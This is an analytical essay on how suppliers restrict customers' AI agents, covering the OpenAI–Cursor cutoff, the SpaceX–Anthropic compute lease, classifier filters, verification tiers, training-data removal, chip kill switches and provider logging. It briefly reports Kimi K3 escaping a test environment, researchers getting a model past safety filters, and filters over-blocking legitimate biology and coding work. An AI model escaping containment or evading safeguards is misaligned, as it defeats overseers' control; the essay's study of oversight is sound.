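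Cursor had several alternatives to OpenAI's models. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said that OpenAI accounted for only about 5 per cent of the tool's model traffic (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, judged that OpenAI had less leverage than it appeared to, because Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had released Grok 4.5 together in July and offered it on every Cursor plan. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that it would add computing power to support Claude in Cursor (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Reuters).

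The 5 per cent figure probably understates what Cursor stood to lose. Truell had reason to play the loss down, and an average over all traffic doesn't show that some developers used OpenAI's models for nearly everything. The figure also covers only the models Cursor already had, and the more serious loss was Astra, which Cursor's competitors would be able to offer. IDC expected the withdrawal to weaken Cursor and make it more dependent on Anthropic. Truell was already talking to OpenAI about a solution while Musk claimed to be indifferent.

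OpenAI had also left a way around its own refusal. On its help page, OpenAI described three ways for developers to keep using its models inside Cursor:

- enter their own OpenAI access key and pay OpenAI directly
- install Codex as an extension
- connect through an account with a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft

OpenAI refused to sell through SpaceX but remained willing to sell to the same people for the same work. IDC notes that a direct contract with each developer could make it easier for OpenAI to trace misuse to an account and act on it.

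The workaround, using a developer's own key or cloud account, covered only chats and agents running locally in the desktop app. It did not cover Cursor's cloud-based background agents or its automations, because those use models that Cursor supplies. The cut-off would therefore have removed OpenAI's models from the agents that work with the least supervision, while developers using the desktop app could have kept them. This followed from how Cursor had built its software, not from a decision about safety, and the unattended agents would have continued with Claude or Grok.

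None of this happened. OpenAI extended the 12 November deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers all the GPT-6 models, including Astra. OpenAI says that the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by the two companies' teams made it possible. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) adds that the deal will give more developers and businesses access to Astra.

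The threat seems to have got OpenAI better terms. That fits the purchasing agent calculation, because Cursor wanted Astra enough to accept conditions but could have survived without it. OpenAI also made a concession, since it had said in August that it could not trust the buyer. By OpenAI's own description, its gains concern the risk of SpaceX copying its models. The dispute was never about whether Cursor's agents did anything dangerous for the developers who used them.

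The length of notice affected both sides' positions. Two and a half months was the most the contract allowed, and it gave Cursor time to negotiate and its users time to rearrange their work. Customers without such a contract may get much less. In May 2026 xAI retired several Grok models with about two weeks' notice. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes a developer who had just spent time and money moving a project to one of them and vowed never to depend on xAI again. European law offers little help. Constantin notes that the EU's cloud switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off.

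In an earlier, similar dispute, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI moved to buy Windsurf, another coding tool. IDC thinks Anthropic treated Cursor differently partly because it wanted to keep its access to SpaceX's computing power.

### SpaceX's claim to take back Anthropic's computing power

Anthropic had begun renting that computing power in May 2026. It took all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and later booked capacity in the larger Colossus 2. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would supply AI companies that took the right steps to make their AI good for humanity. He said SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI engaged in "actions that harm humanity". He also said he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff before agreeing to the lease and had come away impressed.

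This arrangement appears to fit Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers, since the supplier vets its customer and promises to withdraw if the customer does harm. Because the supplier provides computing power to a model developer, withdrawing it would affect everyone who builds agents on Claude, including the firm that sells to hospitals. But nobody outside the two companies knows whether the supplier has the right to withdraw. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, reported for Fortune that the official announcement did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Willison observed that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harming humanity, and called the arrangement a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

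Musk's opinion of Anthropic had changed sharply. Three months before the lease, he had called the company "evil" and accused it of hating Western civilisation. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80 per cent chance of lasting two years and attributed the remaining risk to Musk changing his mind. Anthropic could not know which conduct to avoid, because the effect of a right to withdraw for harm depends on how the person holding it interprets it. A customer who can't predict that interpretation has little reason to change its behaviour in response.

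The contract's ordinary right to cancel is much better documented. SpaceX's share prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), says Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The payments would total nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Within days Musk contradicted the three-year term, describing a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, as The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports. He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the capacity back if computing power became very scarce.

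A supplier that can cancel for any reason needs a clause about harming humanity only so that it can cancel sooner. The companies later amended the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter, compared SpaceX's prospectus with the one that Anthropic filed in October. Anthropic's filing covers two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Neither side can give notice under one of them before January 2027, or under the other before March, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May 2027. If Claude began to do serious harm in December 2026, SpaceX could use its ordinary right to cancel to stop supplying it about four months later. SpaceX could disconnect the machines at once, but without a separate clause allowing that, it would be breaking a contract worth billions.

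SpaceX also had its own strong reasons to rent out the capacity. It was about to sell shares to the public, and having an AI company as a tenant supported its claim to be a serious cloud business. Grok did not need all the chips, and Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, thought Musk would not want billions of dollars' worth of them sitting idle. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. By late October Anthropic was SpaceX's largest customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX therefore had more to lose by taking the capacity back than most suppliers had when they turned a customer away.

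Anthropic's alternatives are harder to judge. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Fortune that the company would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months out, and large AI companies seldom depend on a single data centre. But Anthropic rented Colossus because it was short of computing power, and it immediately used the new capacity to raise usage limits for paying customers. If SpaceX withdrew, Anthropic would probably tighten those limits again. The hospital's purchasing agent might then run more slowly or cost more, but it would still order gloves. A threat against the model developer would have only this weaker effect on individual agents, whether or not they were the problem.

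So far Anthropic and SpaceX have become more dependent on each other. SpaceX supplies Anthropic with computing power, and Anthropic supplies Claude to a coding tool that SpaceX owns, so each could hurt the other by refusing to supply it. This makes a refusal over a passing quarrel less likely, but it discourages a justified refusal just as much.

### Mobileye and Tesla

Mobileye, an Israeli company, made the chip and software that recognised lanes and vehicles in the first version of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver. On 26 July Mobileye announced that it would not work with Tesla beyond the chip then in Tesla's cars. Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, said that a supplier in a partnership needed some control over how the other company used its technology.

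The two companies gave conflicting accounts of the break. Mobileye said that Shashua warned Musk in May 2015 against letting drivers take their hands off the wheel, that Musk agreed, and that Tesla then released a version that drivers could use hands-free. Tesla said that Mobileye learned of Tesla's plans to build its own vision software, tried to force Tesla to abandon them and pay more, and withdrew when Tesla refused. According to Tesla, Mobileye brought up safety afterwards as an excuse. Mobileye denied this.

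Both explanations could be partly right. Mobileye had a real objection, but it was also about to lose the business to Tesla's own software, and its other carmaker customers might not have wanted a supplier associated with fatal crashes. The timing counts against the safety explanation. By its own account, Mobileye knew about hands-free driving from late 2015 and kept supplying chips until after the fatal crash. It also promised to keep supporting the cars already on the road, so its refusal applied to future cars, although its complaint was about how people were driving the existing ones.

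Tesla had a replacement ready within three months. In October 2016 it announced that all its new cars would carry eight cameras and an Nvidia computer running Tesla's own software. At first the new cars lacked some features that older ones had, including automatic emergency braking, and in April 2017 the magazine Consumer Reports lowered its ratings of two Tesla models because that feature was still missing. The supplier had given safety as its reason for withdrawing, but its withdrawal contributed to Tesla delivering cars without automatic emergency braking.

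After the parts changed, Tesla still decided how drivers could use Autopilot, and it let them use it in much the same way as before. In March 2019 a Tesla with the new hardware drove under a lorry crossing another Florida highway, and its driver was killed too. US federal investigators found that the driver had relied too much on Autopilot, and that Tesla had failed to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. Mobileye had made a similar complaint about Tesla in 2016.

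### Firestone and Ford

In August 2000 the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres whose treads could peel off at speed. Most of the fatal accidents had involved the Ford Explorer, and each company blamed the other's product. On 21 May 2001 John Lampe, Firestone's chief executive, wrote to Ford that Firestone would no longer supply it with tyres, ending a relationship that went back almost a century. He said that trust between the companies had broken down and that a substantial number of Explorers had significant safety problems.

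Firestone had a commercial interest in shifting the blame to Ford. It faced lawsuits over the same accidents, and a finding that the Explorer was prone to roll over would have helped its defence. It was also about to lose the sales. The next day Ford announced that it would replace 13 million more Firestone tyres at its own expense, because it had lost confidence in them.

Ford bought tyres from other makers, including Goodyear and Michelin, and the Explorer stayed on sale. Tyres for a given vehicle are close to interchangeable, since the carmaker specifies the size and performance. The only real constraint was how many tyres other makers could produce at short notice. During the 2000 recall, Ford had briefly stopped three truck plants so that tyres meant for new vehicles could go to existing owners. This suggests a supplier with many customers can have some leverage for a few weeks when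 all of them need a replacement at once, even if it has none in the long run.

If Firestone had been right that the Explorer was dangerous, refusing to supply its tyres would not have removed the danger, because the vehicle would have run on another company's tyres. Firestone could withhold tyres but could not recall a car, so it asked the federal safety regulator to investigate the Explorer. The regulator later rejected the request because the data did not set the Explorer apart from similar vehicles.

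### Rotax engines in armed drones

In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones in its war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. Wreckage showed that the drones had engines from Rotax, an Austrian company that makes them for light civilian aircraft. Its Canadian parent, BRP, said it had only recently learned of this. In October BRP suspended deliveries of aircraft engines to countries where it was unclear how they would be used.

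BRP's stated reason and its commercial interest both favored refusing to supply the engines, though it did not compete with the drone's maker, Baykar. BRP earned most of its money from leisure vehicles, so its reputation was worth much more to it than the engines. Of the five suppliers, BRP comes closest to a supplier that refuses because it objects to what the customer does. It acted late, after the drones had been in service for years.

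BRP's refusal did not end production of the TB2. TUSAŞ Engine Industries had already developed an engine, the PD170, for another Turkish drone, and Turkish officials pointed to it as the replacement. Baykar later used that engine in its larger TB3. Baykar also kept selling the TB2 abroad, and Poland ordered 24 in 2021. Canada's government blocked exports of the drone's Canadian-made camera in the same month that BRP acted, but a Turkish company supplied a substitute, so the two refusals together delayed the drone more than they stopped it.

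An engine is also easy to resell. In 2022 Ukraine recovered an Iranian Mohajer-6 drone with a Rotax engine, and Rotax's owner, BRP, said it had never authorised sales to military drone makers in Iran or Russia. A manufacturer can refuse to sell to a buyer and not know that a distributor's customer is supplying that buyer. A hosted model is easier to withhold because an agent needs it again at every step, though pooled accounts and resellers can still hide who is using it.

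### Open-weight models

The drone maker could fall back on an engine from a domestic company. If all the leading AI companies refuse a customer, it can still use an open-weight model. At worst, then, a refusal limits the customer to the best open-weight model, and the closer that model is to the best hosted models, the less the customer loses.

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are now some months behind the best models on sale. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models had lagged the state of the art by about three months on average since 2023. A model that matches another on a benchmark may still be less reliable over a long task. Leading labs also have stronger models that they have not released, but these don't change the options of a customer who has been refused service.

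A gap of a few months between the leading models and open-weight ones matters much more to some customers than to others. The small firm's purchasing agent doesn't need the best model to compare glove prices, so for that firm the gap may be close to zero, and a refusal would only mean the work of switching to another model. A refusal by every leading lab could matter a great deal to someone who wants to break into well-defended computer networks, because only the newest models can do that. But it would only delay them, since if the gap holds, an open-weight model will be able to do the same thing some months later.

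The delay can still be useful because defenders can use the time to repair weaknesses, with help from the models that the labs are withholding from attackers. It is less useful when the harm doesn't depend on anyone being unprepared. For example, an employer that wants to reject job applicants automatically, without human review, can already do so with an older model and will still be able to next year.

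A firm that runs an open-weight model may still face a gatekeeper. The largest open-weight models need more computing hardware than a small firm owns, so the firm would rent it from a cloud company or pay a specialist host. Either can refuse service, but there are many such companies, and a customer turned away by one can take the identical model to another without rewriting anything or losing quality. Hosts therefore have far less leverage than model developers.

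A refusal can also make the remaining danger worse, because a customer that moves to a downloaded model leaves behind the provider's monitoring and any limits built into the product. This is the best argument for imposing conditions before refusing outright. But many customers would rather comply with conditions than move. A hospital may well refuse software that runs on a model without a company behind it, or on one from a country its lawyers worry about, so the small firm selling to it could have far fewer practical choices than models it could download.

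### When a cut-off changes the deployment

A cut-off changes what people can do with an agent when the task needs a capability that only a few suppliers have and all of them refuse. The weapons rules of Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to this because, with some exceptions, both companies refuse to supply their models for targeting. Each company's rule has more effect because the other has one. But competitors can't freely agree on whom to refuse, since joint boycotts can breach competition law, and if one lab relaxes its rule, the others' rules lose their effect. A law that binds every supplier solves that problem within the countries that adopt it.

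When suppliers refuse one at a time, the customer can usually switch suppliers without changing its own decisions. Ford decided which vehicles to sell and Tesla decided how drivers could use Autopilot, and neither company needed its supplier's agreement to continue. Likewise, the small firm chooses its agent's tools and spending limits. A model provider that objects to an agent with no limit on the size of its orders can withdraw the model, but the firm's program will still lack that limit when the firm connects another model.

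A supplier can influence a customer more by setting conditions than by refusing to supply it, provided the customer would find the conditions easier to accept than leaving. OpenAI's dispute with Cursor ended with OpenAI supplying it on conditions, though the dispute was over copying, not what the agents did. Small customers are the easiest to influence. Cursor's owner could use its own models and a friendly rival's, but a firm of ten people that has built everything around one model may accept almost any rule.

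A short delay is more useful against accidents than against misuse. A drone maker that loses its engine supplier starts looking for another at once, so a cut-off has to last for years to achieve anything. In the case of the glove order, an hour's suspension would be enough for someone to notice the new unit and correct it, even if the firm could be using another model by next month. But the provider has to know that something has gone wrong for the suspension to help.

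## Limits built into the product

If the ordering program had rejected any order above a thousand boxes, the glove order would have failed harmlessly without anyone having to notice the mistake. A built-in limit is a restriction that the product itself enforces. It works until somebody removes it, whereas a contract term works only if the customer obeys it or the supplier discovers the breach and responds.

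A model provider can build in limits against dangers that are evident from the request itself, such as a request for help breaking into a computer network. But a provider that serves both hospitals and building contractors can't choose the maximum size of an order, so the small software firm or the hospital has to set it.

### Refusals and filters

Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The tendency to refuse carries over to every product that uses the model, and a firm that only rents the model can't remove it. But a tendency is weaker than a rule, and the model will sometimes refuse a harmless request or carry out a dangerous one.

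For this reason providers also run separate filters. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the main model's responses, and block a response if they detect something potentially harmful. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil the model. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests instead, and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

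A switch of this kind disrupts an agent less than a refusal does, because the agent keeps running and a less capable model handles only that step. If the hospital's purchasing agent had run on Fable 5 in June, a step about laboratory reagents might well have gone to Opus, which could have ordered them equally well.

Anthropic set its filters to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's own tests, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody tried to evade the filters. Outsiders paid to look for a general way past them found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks that no filter can stop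 every such attempt, and that the practical aim is to make success slow and costly.

Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the filters. The order covered foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 to all users on 1 July.

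Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the researchers had not obtained anything unique to Fable 5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, including those of programmers who had nothing to do with the incident. A contract term against hacking has little effect on honest customers, but a filter obstructs them too because it can't distinguish them from dishonest ones.

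According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked because harmful and beneficial work often look the same. Scientists have to grow a germ to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In August 2026 it reported that about 85 per cent fewer biology requests were being diverted to a weaker model. Most people asking about a lab result or a symptom could now use Fable 5, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

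### One model with two levels of access

A filter can examine a request but not the person who makes it. A penetration tester, hired by a company to break into its own network, asks for the same things as a criminal, so the provider can tell them apart only by finding out who they are.

Anthropic now offers a single model under two names, with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Mythos's looser safeguards are the only difference.

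For security work, applicants go through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three levels:

| Level | Who can apply | Work it allows | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Up to 75 |
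| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers | The highest-severity techniques | Up to 25 |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A firm applying for Red Team Access needs outside evidence of its work, such as a testing accreditation. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Some uses, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, remain off limits at every level.

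Anthropic's programme revives the kind of review that OpenAI gave up in 2022, but only for the few customers who want a dangerous ability, which makes the review feasible. The programme also enforces some of its conditions automatically. If an organisation that uses Anthropic's developer console exceeds its number of approved users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit.

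The programme also partly solves a problem with flow-down clauses, which leave a provider depending on its customer to pass the rules on. By default, approval covers only the applicant's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs a separate approval for each service. Under these approvals, the client receives finished work and never prompts the model. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let a firm's customers instruct the unrestricted model directly. Customers who use Claude inside another company's software also need Anthropic's approval. Cursor says in its documentation, reproduced by Tech Dev Notes (2026), that it helps with the application but that any agreement is between the customer and Anthropic.

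Verification has its own drawbacks. Small testing firms without an accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers, which excludes new ones however skilled their staff are. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but has been slower because of demand. It warns that its filters may still block permitted work after approval. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

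### Removing material from the training data

None of these methods is much use for an open-weight model, because people can run it without the developer's filters or identity checks. The developer can instead try to release a model that lacks the dangerous skill.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried building limits into Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that its models got steadily better at exploiting software flaws with further training, although nobody had set out to teach them hacking. It traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage where a model learns by trial and reward. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

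The removal came late in the model's development. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the company's earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more training, so the new model started with whatever K3 had already learned.

Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test. The model received the source code of real software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and up to three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

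| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The further training added 57 points to K3's score, and the removal reduced it by fewer than 10. This is probably because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, so a company can't remove a model's ability to find flaws without damaging its ability to fix them.

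Moonshot's stated goal was to avoid releasing open weights that would push hacking ability beyond what was already available, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. That is a narrower goal than making the model safe. By that standard the removal mattered, because it put K3.1 Pro's hacking ability below that of DeepSeek's model instead of above it. If Moonshot's test is a good guide to real attacks, someone choosing an open model for hacking gained nothing from Kimi's release. Moonshot also had reasons to look careful. K3 had escaped from a test environment in August, the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, and a week before the release China had proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI.

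Leaving a skill out of an open-weight model has an advantage over using a filter, because the limit stays with the model after download and nobody has to run it. People can modify the model to add the skill, but that takes more work than leaving out a filter. The limit also applies to everyone. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure old software that rarely gets a security review, but those organisations can't apply for a version that includes the missing skill.

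### Kill switches and location checks in chips

A kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, would give a chip maker some control over chips it has already sold. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied publicly that the company's chips have no kill switches or back doors and should not have them.

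Reber argued that a hidden control would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could use. Nvidia's chips run in hospital scanners and air traffic radar as well as data centres, so anyone who gained access to the control could do serious damage. He compared it to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since Chinese customers would be unlikely to buy chips that an American company could turn off. The security argument holds regardless of that motive, and a kill switch would also be a poor tool for limiting agents. One chip may serve thousands of customers at once, so disabling it to stop one bad purchasing agent would cut off the other customers too.

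American lawmakers have mostly proposed the milder step of checking where a chip is. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have location verification before export and oblige exporters to report chips that turn up in the wrong place. Congress did not pass it in 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification.

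One method checks a chip's location by timing a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia is still near Malaysia. It would not show what the chip is doing, and it would not stop any misuse unless someone acted on the result.

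In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed software that could estimate a chip's location. Installation was optional, so a company that had smuggled its chips would presumably not install it.

### DJI's no-fly zones

Built-in limits have a longer history in drones. About a decade ago, DJI, a Chinese company and the largest maker of consumer drones, programmed its drones not to fly in certain zones, such as those around major airports. Pilots with permission to fly in a zone could ask DJI to unlock it, and for the most sensitive places they had to send proof. DJI added these limits voluntarily, as no US rule required them.

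On 13 January 2025 DJI announced that it would stop blocking its drones from restricted airspace in the United States. Its app would instead show the official map of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and warn pilots approaching restricted airspace, who could dismiss the warning and fly on.

DJI said it had introduced the block when small drones were new and regulators had not yet written rules for them. The FAA now required most drones to broadcast their identity and position, which helps the authorities find offenders, and the law made the pilot responsible for each flight. DJI had made the same change in several European countries a year earlier and said it had seen no evidence of greater risk there. It also said the block had delayed legitimate work, including that of emergency services, which could not always wait for DJI to unlock a zone.

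Critics included Brendan Schulman, who had run DJI's policy work when the company developed the system. He argued that there was substantial evidence the block had contributed to aviation safety, and that removing it would matter most for pilots who did not know the rules. The timing also looked bad because, four days before the announcement, a drone had hit a firefighting plane over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. DJI replied that it had planned the change long before.

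Figures on drone incursions are inconclusive. The FAA received about a quarter more reports of drones near airports in the first three months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. But the reports are unconfirmed sightings that seldom identify the make of drone, and DJI's update reached its customers gradually. Public alarm about drones over New Jersey in December 2024 had probably also made people more likely to report them. The block also hadn't kept airports clear of drones while it was in force. According to an Associated Press analysis, drones accounted for nearly two thirds of the near mid-air collisions that airline crews reported around the 30 busiest US airports in 2024.

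Schulman's point about uninformed pilots is probably the strongest. Someone determined to fly over an airport could have used another make of drone, but someone who had never heard of restricted airspace would have learned about it when the drone wouldn't take off. An on-screen warning can partly replace the block, though people often dismiss warnings. DJI's customers had no control over the block, but DJI could remove it once it no longer wanted the work or the complaints. Only a law requiring the block could have prevented DJI from removing it.

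### Volvo's emergency braking in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could stop it for a pedestrian. Uber had disabled both whenever its own system was driving.

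Uber had technical reasons for disabling Volvo's automatic braking. Uber's radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so the two could interfere. The car's braking system also had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them at once. Volvo's automatic braking was a limit on a human driver, whom Uber was replacing with software.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system kept switching its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before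 reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Uber relied on the operator behind the wheel to step in, but she was watching a television programme on her phone.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Contributing causes included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and its poor supervision of operators. The board also found that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing what they did had removed a layer of protection.

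Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking active. Its engineers ran 20 variations because nobody could know exactly how Herzberg would have moved if the car had slowed. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, compared with 39 in the actual crash. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and a simulation can't reproduce everything about a dark road. But even a much less favourable result would suggest that she might well have lived.

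Volvo had built in the right limit, emergency braking, but it protected no one because Uber, the integrator, could turn it off. Volvo had no say once Uber had the car and was rewiring its controls. Within days of the crash, Aptiv, which supplied the sensors for Volvo's system, told reporters that Uber had disabled it. Aptiv did this mainly to keep its own product from being blamed. Uber could have resolved the conflict between the two systems before the crash but had not thought it worth doing. Afterward, it changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's emergency braking on during automated driving.

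### When a limit gets in the way

Both Uber and DJI removed a limit that obstructed ordinary work. A limit that often blocks harmless activity gives people a reason to remove it, so blocking legitimate work is a safety problem as well as an inconvenience. An integrator that wants a limit removed seldom intends harm. It wants a product that works, and it may not see what other purpose the limit served.

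A firm that rents a hosted model can't do what Uber did, because the refusals are built into the model and the filters run on the provider's computers. But if a filter keeps interrupting the firm's agent, the easiest fix may be to switch to a less restricted model. Anthropic reduces this temptation by passing flagged requests to a weaker model, so the agent can keep working. Verified access and the narrower biology filter also give legitimate customers less reason to leave.

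Volvo's braking was the kind of independent safeguard that Anthropic's usage policy now requires when an agent controls equipment. Anthropic has to rely on the integrator to install the safeguard and leave it connected, so this built-in limit is no more reliable than the contract term that requires it.

The party best placed to set a limit is one that understands the danger and is not under pressure to remove the limit. For the glove order, that is the hospital, whose ordering system could reject implausible quantities whatever the agent sent. The cap would remain even if the software firm changed the model, the prompts or the whole program. Hospital staff could raise it, but only deliberately, and someone would then have to ask why the hospital needed a hundred times its usual number of gloves.

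## What AI suppliers can see of their customers' agents

The hospital can set a sensible cap on glove orders because it knows how many gloves it uses. Its AI suppliers don't know that. Before a supplier can restrict or suspend a dangerous agent, it has to find that agent among the harmless ones, and its ability to do so depends on what data it receives and what it has promised not to look at.

### What reaches each supplier

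A chip maker sees almost nothing after the sale. It knows how many chips a cloud company bought, but the chips don't send back data about what they are running, and Nvidia's software for estimating a chip's location is optional.

A cloud company sees how much computing power, storage and network traffic each account uses, and in which data centre. It would see the purchasing agent as a small program that runs day and night and exchanges messages with a model provider and some hospitals. A customer service chatbot would look much the same. The firm's code and data sit on the cloud company's machines, but privacy commitments normally stop the company from reading them. The company also can't see what happens outside its own data centres. Microsoft (2025), answering critics of its work for the Israeli military, said it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what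 the Israeli defence ministry runs on other companies' clouds.

The model provider sees the most, because every step of the agent's work passes through its service. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, and these can include the requests, the answers and its classifiers' results. Someone who read the logs could trace each of the agent's purchases.

The provider's logs contain only what the firm's program sent. A "place order" action might send a binding order to the manufacturer at one hospital and add a draft to a queue for a buyer to approve at another. The provider could receive identical text in both cases. But a mistaken order could leave the first hospital with far too many gloves, while the second hospital's buyer could reject it in seconds. The provider also can't see how much the agent's login allows it to spend, or whether the ordering system has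 a cap.

Asking the model why it placed an order would not reliably reveal the reason. Reed and colleagues point out that a model will produce a plausible explanation that need not match how it reached the decision.

### Requests that the provider does not keep

Many hospitals and banks don't want another company to hold their data even for 30 days. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the provider answers each request without storing the request or the answer. OpenAI offers this to customers it approves. Anthropic has similar agreements but still keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy.

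A provider that stores nothing can check each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier ones. For example, a security trainer might reasonably ask for a list of a company's managers, an email in the style of its IT department, or a copy of its login page. If one account asks for all three in a week, it looks more like preparation for stealing passwords, but a classifier that examines each request separately could pass them all.

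In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to this problem. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic began requiring that all requests and answers be retained for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* calls this a huge adjustment for businesses, because it overrode their existing zero-retention agreements and they could not opt out.

In August, OpenAI said it could safely offer its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data. It was testing Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* says the company planned to start introducing the system in September. The company still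 keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material for review, because the law requires it to report them.

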